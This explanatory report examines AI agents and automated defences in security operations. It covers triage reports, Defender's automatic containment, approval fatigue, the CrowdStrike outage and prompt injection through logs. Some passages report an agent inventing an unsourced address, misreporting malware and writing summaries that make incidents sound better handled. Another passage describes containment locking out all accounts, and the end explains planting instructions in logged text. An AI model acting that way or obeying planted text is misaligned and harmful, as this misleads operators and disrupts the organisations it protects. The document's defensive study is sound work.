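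A language model can invent a search result, but this one could not produce images, so a screenshot is good evidence that the source returned what the report claims. On one ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from, a question that a non-expert could also ask.

However, a screenshot cannot show that the agent asked the right question. One analyst complained that a screenshot showed "no results" only because the agent had searched a single type of log. On another ticket, the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background. The agent looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer under investigation. A genuine screenshot of that page would have proved nothing about the computer, but it might well have convinced a non-expert.

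### Instructions that analysts can edit

The agent followed written instructions on what order to search in, when to abandon a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. Analysts could write their own versions and switch between them, and the system recorded which version produced each draft.

On the 55 tickets where analysts used their own instructions, the median similarity between the draft and the filed report was 98.2%, compared with 69.8% on the 38 that used the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts trust the agent more when they can shape it. But the researchers' revised version, which changed only the report's layout, reached 94.2% on 15 tickets. Much of the increase in similarity may therefore come from formatting, which doesn't affect whether the verdict is right.

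Editable instructions are a control because they let analysts correct a recurring mistake without waiting for a developer, but they are also a new source of error. One analyst told the agent in a chat message that everything under the university's domain was harmless. That may be reasonable for one ticket, but as a standing instruction it could hide an attack launched from a hijacked university machine. Nobody measured whether the analysts' edits made the agent's verdicts more or less accurate.

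A non-expert operator can safely change the layout and add facts about the organisation, such as when the backups run. Any instruction to skip a search or treat a kind of activity as harmless should need approval from someone who can investigate alerts. Before approving it, that person can try the new version on old tickets, including some from real attacks, to see whether any verdicts get worse. If a bad instruction still gets through, the operator can use the saved versions to restore an earlier one and find every ticket the bad one affected.

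### Google's incident summaries

A language model can also mislead when it has all the facts. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the records of 50 closed security incidents and asked for summaries of two or three sentences. The study involved 18 Google security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. Fifteen of the 18 compared the AI summaries with the ones colleagues had written at the time.

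The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They said the AI summary contained inaccuracies in 42% of cases, compared with 4% for the human summary, and left out important details in 35%. One AI summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, but the malware's first stage had run. Another claimed that a project's owner was improving security, which the record did not mention. Both errors make the incident sound better handled than it was, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot detect them.

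Some of the omissions may be due to the instructions to avoid technical words and write for a junior colleague, but a non-expert would ask for that kind of summary. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

AI drafts did better once analysts had edited them. Analysts corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the 75 drafts they worked on. Two other analysts then preferred the edited version to the original human summary in 77% of comparisons. Some of that improvement may have come from the analysts having more time than they would during a live incident. The participants also wrote new summaries without AI, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the two reviewers did not assess those.

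The editors could correct the drafts because they had the full record and knew how to read it. A non-expert who approves a fluent summary without that record or the knowledge to read it does not provide the same check.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations helped people catch an AI's mistakes in some recent experiments but not in others. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the reader has something to check the explanation against.

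The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered questions from the LSAT, a reasoning test for law school applicants. When the AI gave a wrong answer, they recovered from the error 47.5% of the time if it also gave an explanation and 27.5% of the time if it gave only the answer. But an LSAT question contains everything needed to judge the answer, while the fact that settles a security alert may be in a log that nobody has searched.

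Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found no such benefit when 19 students judged AI answers to maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. In larger tests with other AI models as judges, the more accurate models tended to give explanations that made their errors harder to spot. Rewording the explanations did not help, but adding outside information, such as the results of a separate fact-check, did. If the same holds for security, buying a more accurate model will not make its reports easier to check.

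*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 non-experts on AI fact-checks of public claims, with the underlying documents one click away. Participants accepted wrong AI verdicts about as often with a written explanation as without one. Among those given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. This suggests that a well-written explanation can discourage people from looking at the evidence. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much that access helped. The AI was also wrong half the time, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be of a SOC tool that is usually right.

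Participants in that study opened the documents far more often than people click on links to outside sources. Earlier studies put that click rate at 10% to 28%. Even so, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that clickable sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, whereas explanations made them more likely to.

Only one of these experiments used security alerts. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 analysts and 12 graduate students to judge alerts that came with different kinds of explanation. They were right 71% of the time with a short written explanation and 78% with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the AI's recommendation. Novices tended to trust the written explanations too much.

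Each participant judged only four alerts per type of explanation, so the gap amounts to about seven judgements out of 96. An optional written explanation beneath a confidence bar did at least as well as the counterfactual, at 82%. Rajhans also works for a security vendor. The result is therefore tentative, but Ndichu and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are also useful for suggesting what to investigate next.

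Showing people everything the agent did is not a good substitute. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket held only two. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display.

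Much of an agent's log is irrelevant to checking its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web tasks and found that an agent took about 12 steps on average, of which only three mattered for checking the answer. Their software picks out the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place, so the user can change a filter and see what happens. This made checking faster in a test with 14 people, but the software missed about one in seven of the pages that mattered, so the operator still needs access to the full record.

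### What to show a non-expert

These studies suggest that a report for a non-expert should show the claim, its source, what the agent did not check and what would change the verdict. No study described here has tested this combination on non-expert operators. For the bookkeeper's laptop, where a spreadsheet started a command-line program, the report might look like this:

| Part of the report | Example | What the operator can do |
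|---|---|---|
| Claim | The accounting add-in installed on Monday started the program. | Ask the bookkeeper whether she installed it. |
| Source | A screenshot of the laptop's record, with a link that repeats the search using the same dates and filters. | Check that the laptop, time and program match the alert. |
| Not checked | The search of account sign-ins timed out. The agent did not search other laptops. | Ask for both searches before closing the alert. |
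| What would change the verdict | A sign-in from an unfamiliar place, or an add-in file that differs from the publisher's copy. | Ask an analyst to check both. |

The claim has to be specific enough for the operator to check, such as "someone installed an add-in on Monday" rather than "benign activity". The source should include a screenshot and a live link. The link lets the operator widen the search, and the screenshot shows the logs as they were when the agent checked them, in case they later change or expire.

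The language model should not produce the list of missing checks, because it may leave out a search for the same reason it failed to run it. An expert can decide in advance which searches each type of alert needs, and ordinary software can compare that list with the searches the agent completed. The model can suggest what would change its verdict, but its suggestions may also be wrong, so the operator should treat them as further things to check.

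If a required search failed or never ran, the software can keep the alert open until someone runs the search or an expert agrees to close the alert without it. The operator then doesn't have to notice that the search is missing or judge whether it matters.

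## Microsoft's automatic attack disruption and the choice between approval and undo

Unlike the university's read-only agent, Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, can act on what it finds. Its automatic attack disruption feature, a form of act-then-review, cuts computers off from the network and disables accounts without waiting for approval. Many non-expert operators may already have it. Defender for Business, the small-business edition, includes the feature, and a 2023 Microsoft launch post described it as "on by default" and recommended it to small and medium businesses that lack security expertise.

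### How Defender decides to act

According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender combines signals from email, accounts, applications, documents, devices and networks into a single incident. It then identifies the devices and accounts the attacker is using and contains them. The alert on the bookkeeper's laptop might not trigger this on its own, but it might if it were followed by a strange sign-in and attempts to reach other computers.

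Several kinds of machine learning contribute to the decision, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. The result is one of a fixed set of actions, so Defender has less freedom here than an AI agent, but the customer can't read the procedure in advance as they could with a playbook.

Microsoft says it keeps confidence at 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data. By confidence it means precision, so about 99 of every 100 containments should be responses to genuine attacks. It tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely, and its experts continue to review what the system does.

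This figure is more useful than the word "game-changing" in the same document, but it still comes from the seller. Microsoft judges which containments were correct, partly with machine learning, and its overview doesn't break the figure down by type of system or size of customer. Precision also doesn't count the attacks that Defender fails to contain.

### What it does to devices and accounts

Defender has four main containment actions:

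| Action | Effect | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Other computers running Defender block traffic to and from the device | Traffic with equipment that does not run Defender |
| Isolate device (preview) | The device loses most of its network access for a limited time | The device's link to required security services |
| Disable user | Defender suspends the account in the organisation's directory | Other accounts |
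| Contain user | Computers running Defender block the account's attempts to reach them | The account itself, which stays enabled in the directory |

For some critical systems, Defender blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic so they can keep running. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* gives domain controllers (the servers that check sign-ins) and DNS servers as examples. This is a sensible way to avoid an AI quarantining the main DNS server, but a clinic shouldn't assume that Defender will treat its patient records system the same way.

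Automatic isolation is the newest of the four actions. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reported in May 2026 that the isolation applies to workstations and expires after a set period unless an operator ends it sooner.

### What the operator sees

In the Defender portal, an "Attack Disruption" tag appears beside the incident, a yellow banner describes the action, and a diagram shows which devices and accounts Defender has contained. The operator can also subscribe to email notifications. An isolated Windows computer shows its user a notice on the screen, but an isolated Mac or Linux machine doesn't.

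The Action center page lists everything Defender has done, but Microsoft explains that this history doesn't show whether an action is still in force. An operator might see that Defender contained the bookkeeper's account and not realise that a colleague released it an hour ago. A newer column, still in preview, shows the current status.

One of the main event tables records the traffic that Defender blocked because of a containment, but not the containment itself. When Defender disables an account in a local directory, it normally acts through the domain controller's own system account, so someone reading only that directory's log could have trouble telling that an AI made the decision. The operator should therefore save the Defender incident along with the logs.

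Even professionals can mistake an automatic defence for part of an attack. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025, which Marcio Enriquez recounted in a student paper for the SANS Institute. Someone typed their password into a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, thought the attack was spreading and called in the security leadership.

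Here the containment was probably justified, but the confusion still caused an emergency. A non-expert would be even more likely to mistake containment for an attack or a network fault. Email notifications would help, especially if they go to an address that still works if Defender disables the operator's account.

### How to undo an action

To undo an action, the operator selects the device and releases it, or selects the account and enables it. Microsoft says its customers can undo every automatic action. This is broadly true, but the device documentation lists several complications.

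A computer that reaches the internet through a web proxy (an intermediate server that many offices use) might not recover from isolation. A computer that sends all its traffic through a VPN can lose contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated, so it may never receive the instruction to release it. Microsoft recommends settings that avoid both problems, but somebody has to apply them beforehand. If an isolated Windows computer stops responding, an administrator can download a script that forces its release. The script works only on that computer and expires after three days.

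Isolation can also affect more than the operator expects. If the isolated machine is a Hyper-V server, which runs several virtual computers, all of them lose their network connection. The portal may show one isolated device while the office loses its phones, files and booking system.

Releasing a device restores its connection but not the work that people lost while it was offline. If the threat was real, releasing the device also puts the attacker back on the network. A non-expert can release the device but may need an expert to judge whether it is safe, so the undo process needs to include an expert's phone number.

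### Exclusions and a misleading setting

An administrator can exclude certain accounts, device groups or IP addresses from Defender's automated responses in advance. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because an attacker who takes over an excluded account or device can continue undisturbed. The exclusion list should therefore be short, and a person should be ready to respond to alerts about anything on it.

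A less drastic option is to keep selected connections open during isolation. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* describes how an administrator can exempt particular programs, addresses or services. A clinic could use this to keep a workstation connected to one essential system, although an attacker on the workstation might use the same connection.

Device groups have five automation settings, from full automation to no automated response. The three intermediate settings, whose names start with "Semi", require approval for some or all of Defender's ordinary repairs. Attack disruption still acts without approval under these settings, according to Microsoft's configuration guide, although an operator who selects "Semi - require approval for all folders" could reasonably expect Defender to require approval before isolating a laptop. To exclude a group from attack disruption, the operator has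 to choose "No automated response", which also turns off automated investigation.

Customers can opt out of attack disruption altogether and still receive its alerts, which amounts to detect-only mode for this feature. But they have to open a support case and explain why. That may be acceptable for a planned change, but it is no use as an emergency stop.

### Has it contained the wrong things?

Well-documented cases in which attack disruption contained something harmless are hard to find, though companies have little reason to publicise an outage that their own security software caused. On a Microsoft forum, an administrator posting as mtcsb asked how to switch off all automated actions on accounts. Another practitioner replied that the feature had seldom triggered for him and was "100% justified" every time. That is one person's experience, but it fits Microsoft's claim of high precision.

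*Level up your defense*, a post by a Microsoft employee (eyalh, 2025), gives an example in which 44% of the accounts that attack disruption had disabled were still disabled two weeks later. The post suggests that nobody needed them. This seems plausible for old university accounts, but some owners may have been away or not known whom to ask. The post doesn't mention anyone contacting the owners.

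The most worrying evidence is a laboratory test in which Enriquez built a small network with 18 accounts and imitated an attacker working through several of them. According to CSO Online, Defender disabled all 18, including the local administrator, and nobody could get into the domain. An attacker could in principle make Defender lock everyone out.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. The company recommends keeping attack disruption on and excluding particular accounts or devices where necessary. An emergency administrator account is a good candidate for exclusion, because if it is contained too, the people who need to undo the containment may be unable to sign in. Some organisations had a more serious version of this problem in the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when they lost the console itself. An organisation can keep the emergency account's password offline and treat any use of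 the account as an alarm.

### Attacks that move faster than people

The best argument for acting first is that an attacker can do a lot of damage while the software waits for approval. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC, in which Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after first detecting the attack. Defender took 102 seconds to decide and 26 to act. If it had asked for approval before isolating the workstation, the malicious program could have kept running until somebody replied.

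The story is marketing, and it can't show what would have happened without the isolation. In Microsoft's own timeline, the user opened the malicious file sometime between 08:30 and 09:22 and the first detection came at 09:23, so the attacker may have had much longer than 128 seconds. Waiting for a person to approve the isolation would still have added to the delay.

Attackers also work when people are asleep. In another case Microsoft reported, the first sign of an attack on a medical research laboratory appeared at about 4 a.m. on a Friday in August 2023. A small clinic with one IT generalist might not have seen an approval request for hours.

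The case for requiring approval is that automatic containment can itself stop the business, as in Enriquez's laboratory. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that automatic containment matters most where the security team is short of resources. He also warned that attackers can exploit it to disrupt administrators' accounts if nobody has configured it carefully. Teams short of resources are often the least able to do that configuration.

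### Five levels of autonomy

An organisation can use different policies for different situations. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) propose five levels of AI autonomy, from manual work to full autonomy. At the levels in between, the AI does a growing share of the work while people keep a role in decisions. The right level depends on how complex the task is, how critical the affected system is and how far people can trust the AI with the task.

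An organisation can let Defender isolate a laptop with almost full autonomy, while people still investigate the cause and clean the machine. The same organisation might require approval before Defender acts on its main server.

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with an "AI-Avatar", a ChatGPT-based assistant that they developed over two years using attack-and-defence exercises. It helped analysts with detection, triage and response in a simulated SOC. The researchers report that it reduced analysts' workload and improved coordination.

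The exercise shows that an AI assistant can work alongside analysts in this kind of arrangement. A simulation can't show how often the AI would be wrong in a particular company, or how much harm a wrongful containment would do there, because no real customers or patients depend on the simulated network. Because the assistant supported analysts, its results may not apply to an office manager.

### When acting first is worth it

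A simple calculation can help decide which actions need approval. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, D the damage avoided by acting now rather than after approval, and W the harm a mistaken action causes until someone undoes it.

If the threat is real, acting first saves D. If it isn't, acting first costs W. On average, then, acting first saves pD and costs (1 − p)W, and it is the better choice when:

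pD > (1 − p)W

For now, this assumes that the approver always gives the right answer. Suppose p is 0.95 and D is £20,000, so that pD is £19,000:

| System | W | Average cost of acting first, (1 − p)W | Better choice | Lowest p that justifies acting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | £300 | £15 | Act first | 1.5% |
| Clinical server | £500,000 | £25,000 | Ask first | 96.2% |
| Clinical server, undo takes half as long | £250,000 | £12,500 | Act first | 92.6% |

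Acting first is so clearly better for the laptop that the exact probability hardly matters, but the same AI with the same confidence should ask before acting on the server. If the organisation can undo the server action in half the time, W falls to £250,000 and the AI should act first there too. Faster undo therefore justifies more autonomy, even if the AI's judgement hasn't improved.

The table assumes that the cost grows steadily with the length of the outage. Say the £500,000 comes from ten hours at £50,000 an hour. Acting first is then worthwhile if someone can restore the server within 7.6 hours. An experienced engineer might recognise the yellow banner and restore it in two. A non-expert might spend the morning checking the router and the afternoon looking for someone who can say whether release is safe. The same wrongful action therefore has a W several times higher when a non-expert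 is on duty.

A non-expert may also be slow to approve, which raises D. If a request goes unanswered overnight and the expected damage doubles to £40,000, pD becomes £38,000 and acting first is better even with the ten-hour outage. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the operator would be slower to approve or to undo. Approving may take one tap on a phone, whereas undoing requires the operator to notice the problem, find its cause and judge whether release is safe.

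If isolation expired automatically after four hours, the mistake in this example would cost at most £200,000, even if nobody noticed it. But a computer under real attack would also reconnect after four hours unless somebody extended the isolation.

### Why frequent prompts weaken approval

Approvers make mistakes, and they make more when they have a lot to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, can ask permission before running commands or changing files.

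Users approve 97% of these permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, a separate AI check that can block commands, stopped 89% of the same commands.

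The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Human review on top of the AI check would also have added little, because people refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI check let through.

Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and they were programming rather than supervising a SOC. Even so, the result is bad enough that nobody should assume a person will notice a dangerous request just because it appears on the screen.

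Part of the reason is that agreeing is usually right and saves time, an incentive Bono's analysts also had. After dozens of uneventful approvals, the next request looks like another interruption. Some people eventually turn the requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

Users are more critical of larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but 3% of its individual requests. Part of the gap may be due to people wanting a different plan rather than a safer one. The gap still suggests that a SOC should ask for approval rarely, and present one complete decision ("isolate these two laptops and disable this account") instead of separate commands.

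Approval errors also change the calculation. Let c be the share of wrongful actions that the approver refuses. If the approver still approves every justified action, acting first is better when:

pD > c(1 − p)W

For the clinical server, pD is £19,000 and (1 − p)W is £25,000, so approval is worth the delay only if the approver refuses more than 76% of wrongful actions. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. In Bono's phishing trial, professional analysts who could see the AI's verdicts rejected 46% of the planted false alarms. Neither task is the same as approving a containment, but both rates are far below 76%. If the approver accepts nearly everything, the delay gives the attacker more time and most wrongful actions still go through.

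### Where the rule fails

The rule is very sensitive to p when a mistake would be expensive. The server's threshold is 96.2%, so acting first would be right if Microsoft's 99% applied to this server, but wrong if the true figure were 95%. A small organisation can't tell from experience which figure applies. Even if only 95% of containments were justified, it would have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes in the first 20.

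An average across all customers may not apply to an unusual network. Microsoft argues that a detection on a critical system is more likely to be genuine because fewer harmless events happen there. That could be true of a domain controller, but a supplier's remote maintenance on a clinical server might look much like an attack.

Mistakes can also come in batches. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender “obliterating” users with false password alerts* describes administrators receiving waves of incorrect warnings about reused passwords. One administrator received 17 in a day, and every one they had checked was false. Those were only alerts, but a similar fault in a containment rule could disable many accounts at once. The rule treats each action separately, so it would not detect when Defender disables the last account that can undo the others.

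An attacker may be able to cause the same damage on purpose. In Enriquez's test, the accounts behaved as if an attacker were using them, so the containments might well count as correct in a precision measure. The harm came from the scale of the response. The rule counts W only when the threat is false, but the response to a real threat can also do more damage than the attack. A limit on how many accounts the AI can disable at once would address this better than a higher confidence threshold.

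Finally, some harm can't sensibly be priced. The £500,000 for the clinical server might cover cancelled appointments and staff time, but not the harm to a patient who gets the wrong drug because a doctor couldn't open their record. If a wrongful containment could injure someone, the clinic shouldn't rely on the calculation alone, even a favourable one. It can exclude that server from full containment and send its alerts straight to someone who can investigate at any hour and block only the attacker's connections.

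## The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 and recovery by people who were not specialists

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is relevant because a trusted, automated security tool disabled the computers it was protecting, and its maker later explained in detail how that happened. No AI decision caused the failure. An operator can reverse one of Defender's containments only if the console and the affected computer both still work, but in the CrowdStrike failure the computers wouldn't start.

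CrowdStrike sells an EDR product named Falcon, and calls the software on each computer a sensor. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update for Windows sensors at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were offline throughout that period were not affected, nor were Macs or Linux machines. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

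### A missing value

The faulty update contained pattern-matching rules written by engineers and did not change the AI models in the Falcon sensor. Such rules let CrowdStrike respond to a new attack technique without replacing the whole sensor.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that went unnoticed for nearly five months. In February 2024, the company added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. The definition of the detection rules had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

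The missing value did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read that one. CrowdStrike's tests used wildcards there too, and four rules released in March and April worked normally. On 19 July the company released two more, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The validation software passed this rule because it was also written for 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and reached an invalid memory address.

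If an ordinary program makes this error, usually only that program crashes. But part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where the same error crashes the whole computer. This part loads early to catch malware that runs before other programs start. Because the faulty file was stored on the disk, a computer could crash again every time it restarted.

Neither approve-first nor detect-only mode would have prevented the crashes. There was no containment action for a person to approve, and the new rules were only meant to gather telemetry. CrowdStrike did not exclude customers who used Falcon only to observe from its description of the affected computers. Detect-only mode limits the actions an AI can take, but the vendor's software is still on every computer and can crash it.

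### Why withdrawing the update was not enough

Withdrawing the update stopped more computers from downloading it, but a computer that kept crashing during start-up couldn't stay running long enough to receive a corrected file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, people had to apply the fix on each computer by hand unless an administrator could automate it.

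Commands published by the security company Reveald (2024) show what the manual repair involved:

1. Start the computer in the Windows Recovery Environment, a small repair system separate from the main copy of Windows.
2. Enter the recovery key if BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, protects the disk.
3. Open a command prompt and find the drive that contains Windows, which in the recovery environment is usually not C:.
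4. Delete the file whose name starts with "C-00000291" from CrowdStrike's folder.
5. Restart the computer.

This requires someone to be at the computer with the right key and to type a delete command correctly, but it doesn't require any skill at investigating attacks.

Getting the recovery key can be the hardest part of the recovery. If an organisation keeps its recovery keys only on a central server and that server has crashed too, someone has to repair the server first, and the key needed to do that may be stored on the same server.

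Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. Even a thousand engineers would have had 8,500 computers each to repair, so customers' own staff and contractors must have done most of the work. CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July, ten days after the failure, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. But this figure includes computers that never crashed, so it doesn't show how long a particular hospital or small office had to wait, or who did the repairs there.

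Suppose an office has 30 crashed computers and each repair takes 20 minutes. One IT generalist would need ten hours. If two colleagues could help by following printed instructions, the three of them would finish in three hours and 20 minutes.

### What to keep on paper

An organisation can't write down the fix in advance, because the next failure will probably involve a different file. It can still prepare most of what the person at the keyboard needs:

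- the phone number of someone who can say whether this is a software failure or an attack
- the steps for reaching the recovery environment and command prompt, with photographs
- the recovery key for each computer
- the order in which to repair the computers
- a blank space for the vendor's instructions

The call comes first because a non-expert can't tell from 30 blue screens whether an attacker is responsible. The instructions should come from a phone number or web address already on the sheet, since an attacker could exploit the confusion by sending a fake repair command. Staff can read the vendor's website on a phone using mobile data.

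Anyone with both a printed key and its computer can read the disk, so the office should keep the keys locked up away from the computers and update them when it replaces a machine. To test the sheet, the operator can give a receptionist a spare laptop and see whether the receptionist can reach the command prompt without help, which doesn't require deleting anything.

### Staged release and the right to wait

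CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault, but releasing the update to a small group first would probably have revealed it, because crashed computers stop reporting. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a small test group, then to progressively larger groups, waiting at each stage. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft has said that its security partners must release all product updates gradually and monitor the effects.

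Staged release is less useful against faults that have no obvious symptoms. CrowdStrike says it should catch crashes, surges in false positives and poor performance. A rule that misses more attacks causes none of these, and neither does a new version of an AI triage agent that wrongly closes more alerts, so either could pass through every stage. An operator is more likely to notice such a fault by running the same test before and after an update, for instance with disabled copies of known phishing emails.

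Before the failure, customers could keep the sensor one or two versions behind the latest. CrowdStrike explains that this setting applied to the sensor software and its AI models, but not to the rules. A customer who stayed two versions behind would still have received the faulty update if their version was 7.11 or later. As with Defender's "Semi" settings, a customer could easily think the control covered more than it did. CrowdStrike has since let customers choose where and when new rules arrive.

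A two-hour delay would have protected a customer from this failure, but only because other customers received the update first. If everyone had waited two hours, the computers would have crashed two hours later. A vendor can solve this problem with a staged release, in which it decides which customers receive the update first.

Waiting also leaves systems unprotected against the newest attacks. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* describes two serious flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites. Researchers built a working attack on one within about a day of its disclosure, and about 29 million services were still vulnerable nearly two weeks later. Those services needed software patches rather than detection rules, but the speed suggests that a delay of a few hours is much safer than a delay of several weeks.

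A small clinic could send new rules to most of its computers immediately, and to one reception computer and one treatment-room computer a few hours later. If an update crashed the first group, staff could still look up appointments on the other two, and the operator would have time to pause the update there. The patient records server is a harder case, because losing it to a bad update or an attacker would harm the clinic most.

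### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's most direct response is quick machine recovery, a feature of newer versions of Windows 11. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives admins one policy to manage Windows patches and fixes* (2026), a computer that fails to start twice in a row enters the recovery environment, where it can download and apply a fix from Microsoft. If this works, nobody has to delete a file by hand.

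But Microsoft has to publish a fix first. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, notes that the feature doesn't return a computer to an earlier state. Microsoft calls it a "best-effort feature" that may not solve every problem.

The feature may also be switched off. Microsoft's *Recovery options in Windows* says it is on by default in Windows Home, but an administrator may need to enable it on business computers. Windows Server 2025 gained it in October 2026, off by default, according to IT-Administrator's *Quick Machine Recovery für Windows Server 2025*. The magazine adds that the feature needs a wired connection or Wi-Fi with an ordinary password, and doesn't work with 802.1X, a sign-in system common on larger organisations' networks.

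Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's Autopatch service, which some organisations use to manage updates, holds recovery fixes for manual approval by default. An operator with 30 computers that won't start might therefore have a repair available but no working computer on which to approve it. Automatic approval makes more sense here than for most actions, because a bad fix can do little further harm to a computer that already won't start.

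Two other tools don't depend on Microsoft diagnosing the fault:

| Tool | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time restore | Returns the whole computer to a snapshot up to three days old | Loses any local work since the snapshot |
| Cloud Rebuild (preview) | Downloads and installs a fresh copy of Windows | Erases everything on the system drive |

Point-in-time restore became generally available in June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*). It is probably easier than Cloud Rebuild for a non-expert, who starts the computer in the recovery environment, enters the BitLocker key and picks a snapshot. However, *Scalable Windows Resiliency with new recovery tools* (Vargas, 2025) warns that the restored computer might still not start. The computer could also download the faulty update again if the vendor hasn't withdrawn it. *Windows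 11 can now reinstall itself from the cloud* (Tom's Hardware) describes Cloud Rebuild as useful when Windows is too damaged to start, but a clinic would need backups of anything stored on the computer.

Microsoft now also lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* announced that the Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on 17 November 2026. The platform lets a product monitor and block activity without its own kernel code, so a fault in the product is less likely to crash the computer. CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in early 2027, when Microsoft also plans a preview for Defender. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its existing kernel protection, so Falcon will probably keep some code in the kernel.

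IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft hasn't banned security products from the kernel, and that a product running outside it can still freeze or apply the wrong rules. Moving code out of the kernel doesn't prevent bad decisions, so an AI that wrongly isolated every computer in a clinic would cause the same disruption wherever its code ran.

There appears to be no public account of quick machine recovery repairing computers in a real mass outage. This may be because such outages are rare. Microsoft's *Windows device recovery in 2026* (2026) lists seven situations in which a computer needs recovery, from more to less common, and puts mass start-up failures last. Falcon doesn't yet support the new platform, so that support hasn't been tested in a real failure either.

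Organisations can at least rehearse recovery using a test mode that simulates a crash and runs quick machine recovery, as Windows Latest (2025) demonstrated. A rehearsal can show whether a computer reaches Microsoft's service over the office network, but not how long Microsoft would take to produce a fix in a real outage. Until the fix arrived, the clinic would still depend on its printed keys and instructions.

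## Attacks that reach the AI through the logs it reads

An attacker can mislead a SOC's AI without causing any visible fault, because the AI has to read text that attackers write. When someone tries to sign in with a made-up username or requests a web page that doesn't exist, the system records that name or address. A phishing email consists almost entirely of the attacker's own words. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) adds firewall logs, support tickets and suppliers' bulletins to the list.

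Attackers can use any of these for prompt injection. The underlying weakness is that the AI fails to separate its instructions from the content it is examining, which Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully fix this weakness, only make attacks less likely or less harmful, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

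A SOC automatically collects hostile requests, including those its firewall blocks, so text that an attacker puts in a request can reach the AI that reads the logs. An attacker who hides text in a document depends on someone asking an AI to read it.

### From a log entry to a harmful repair

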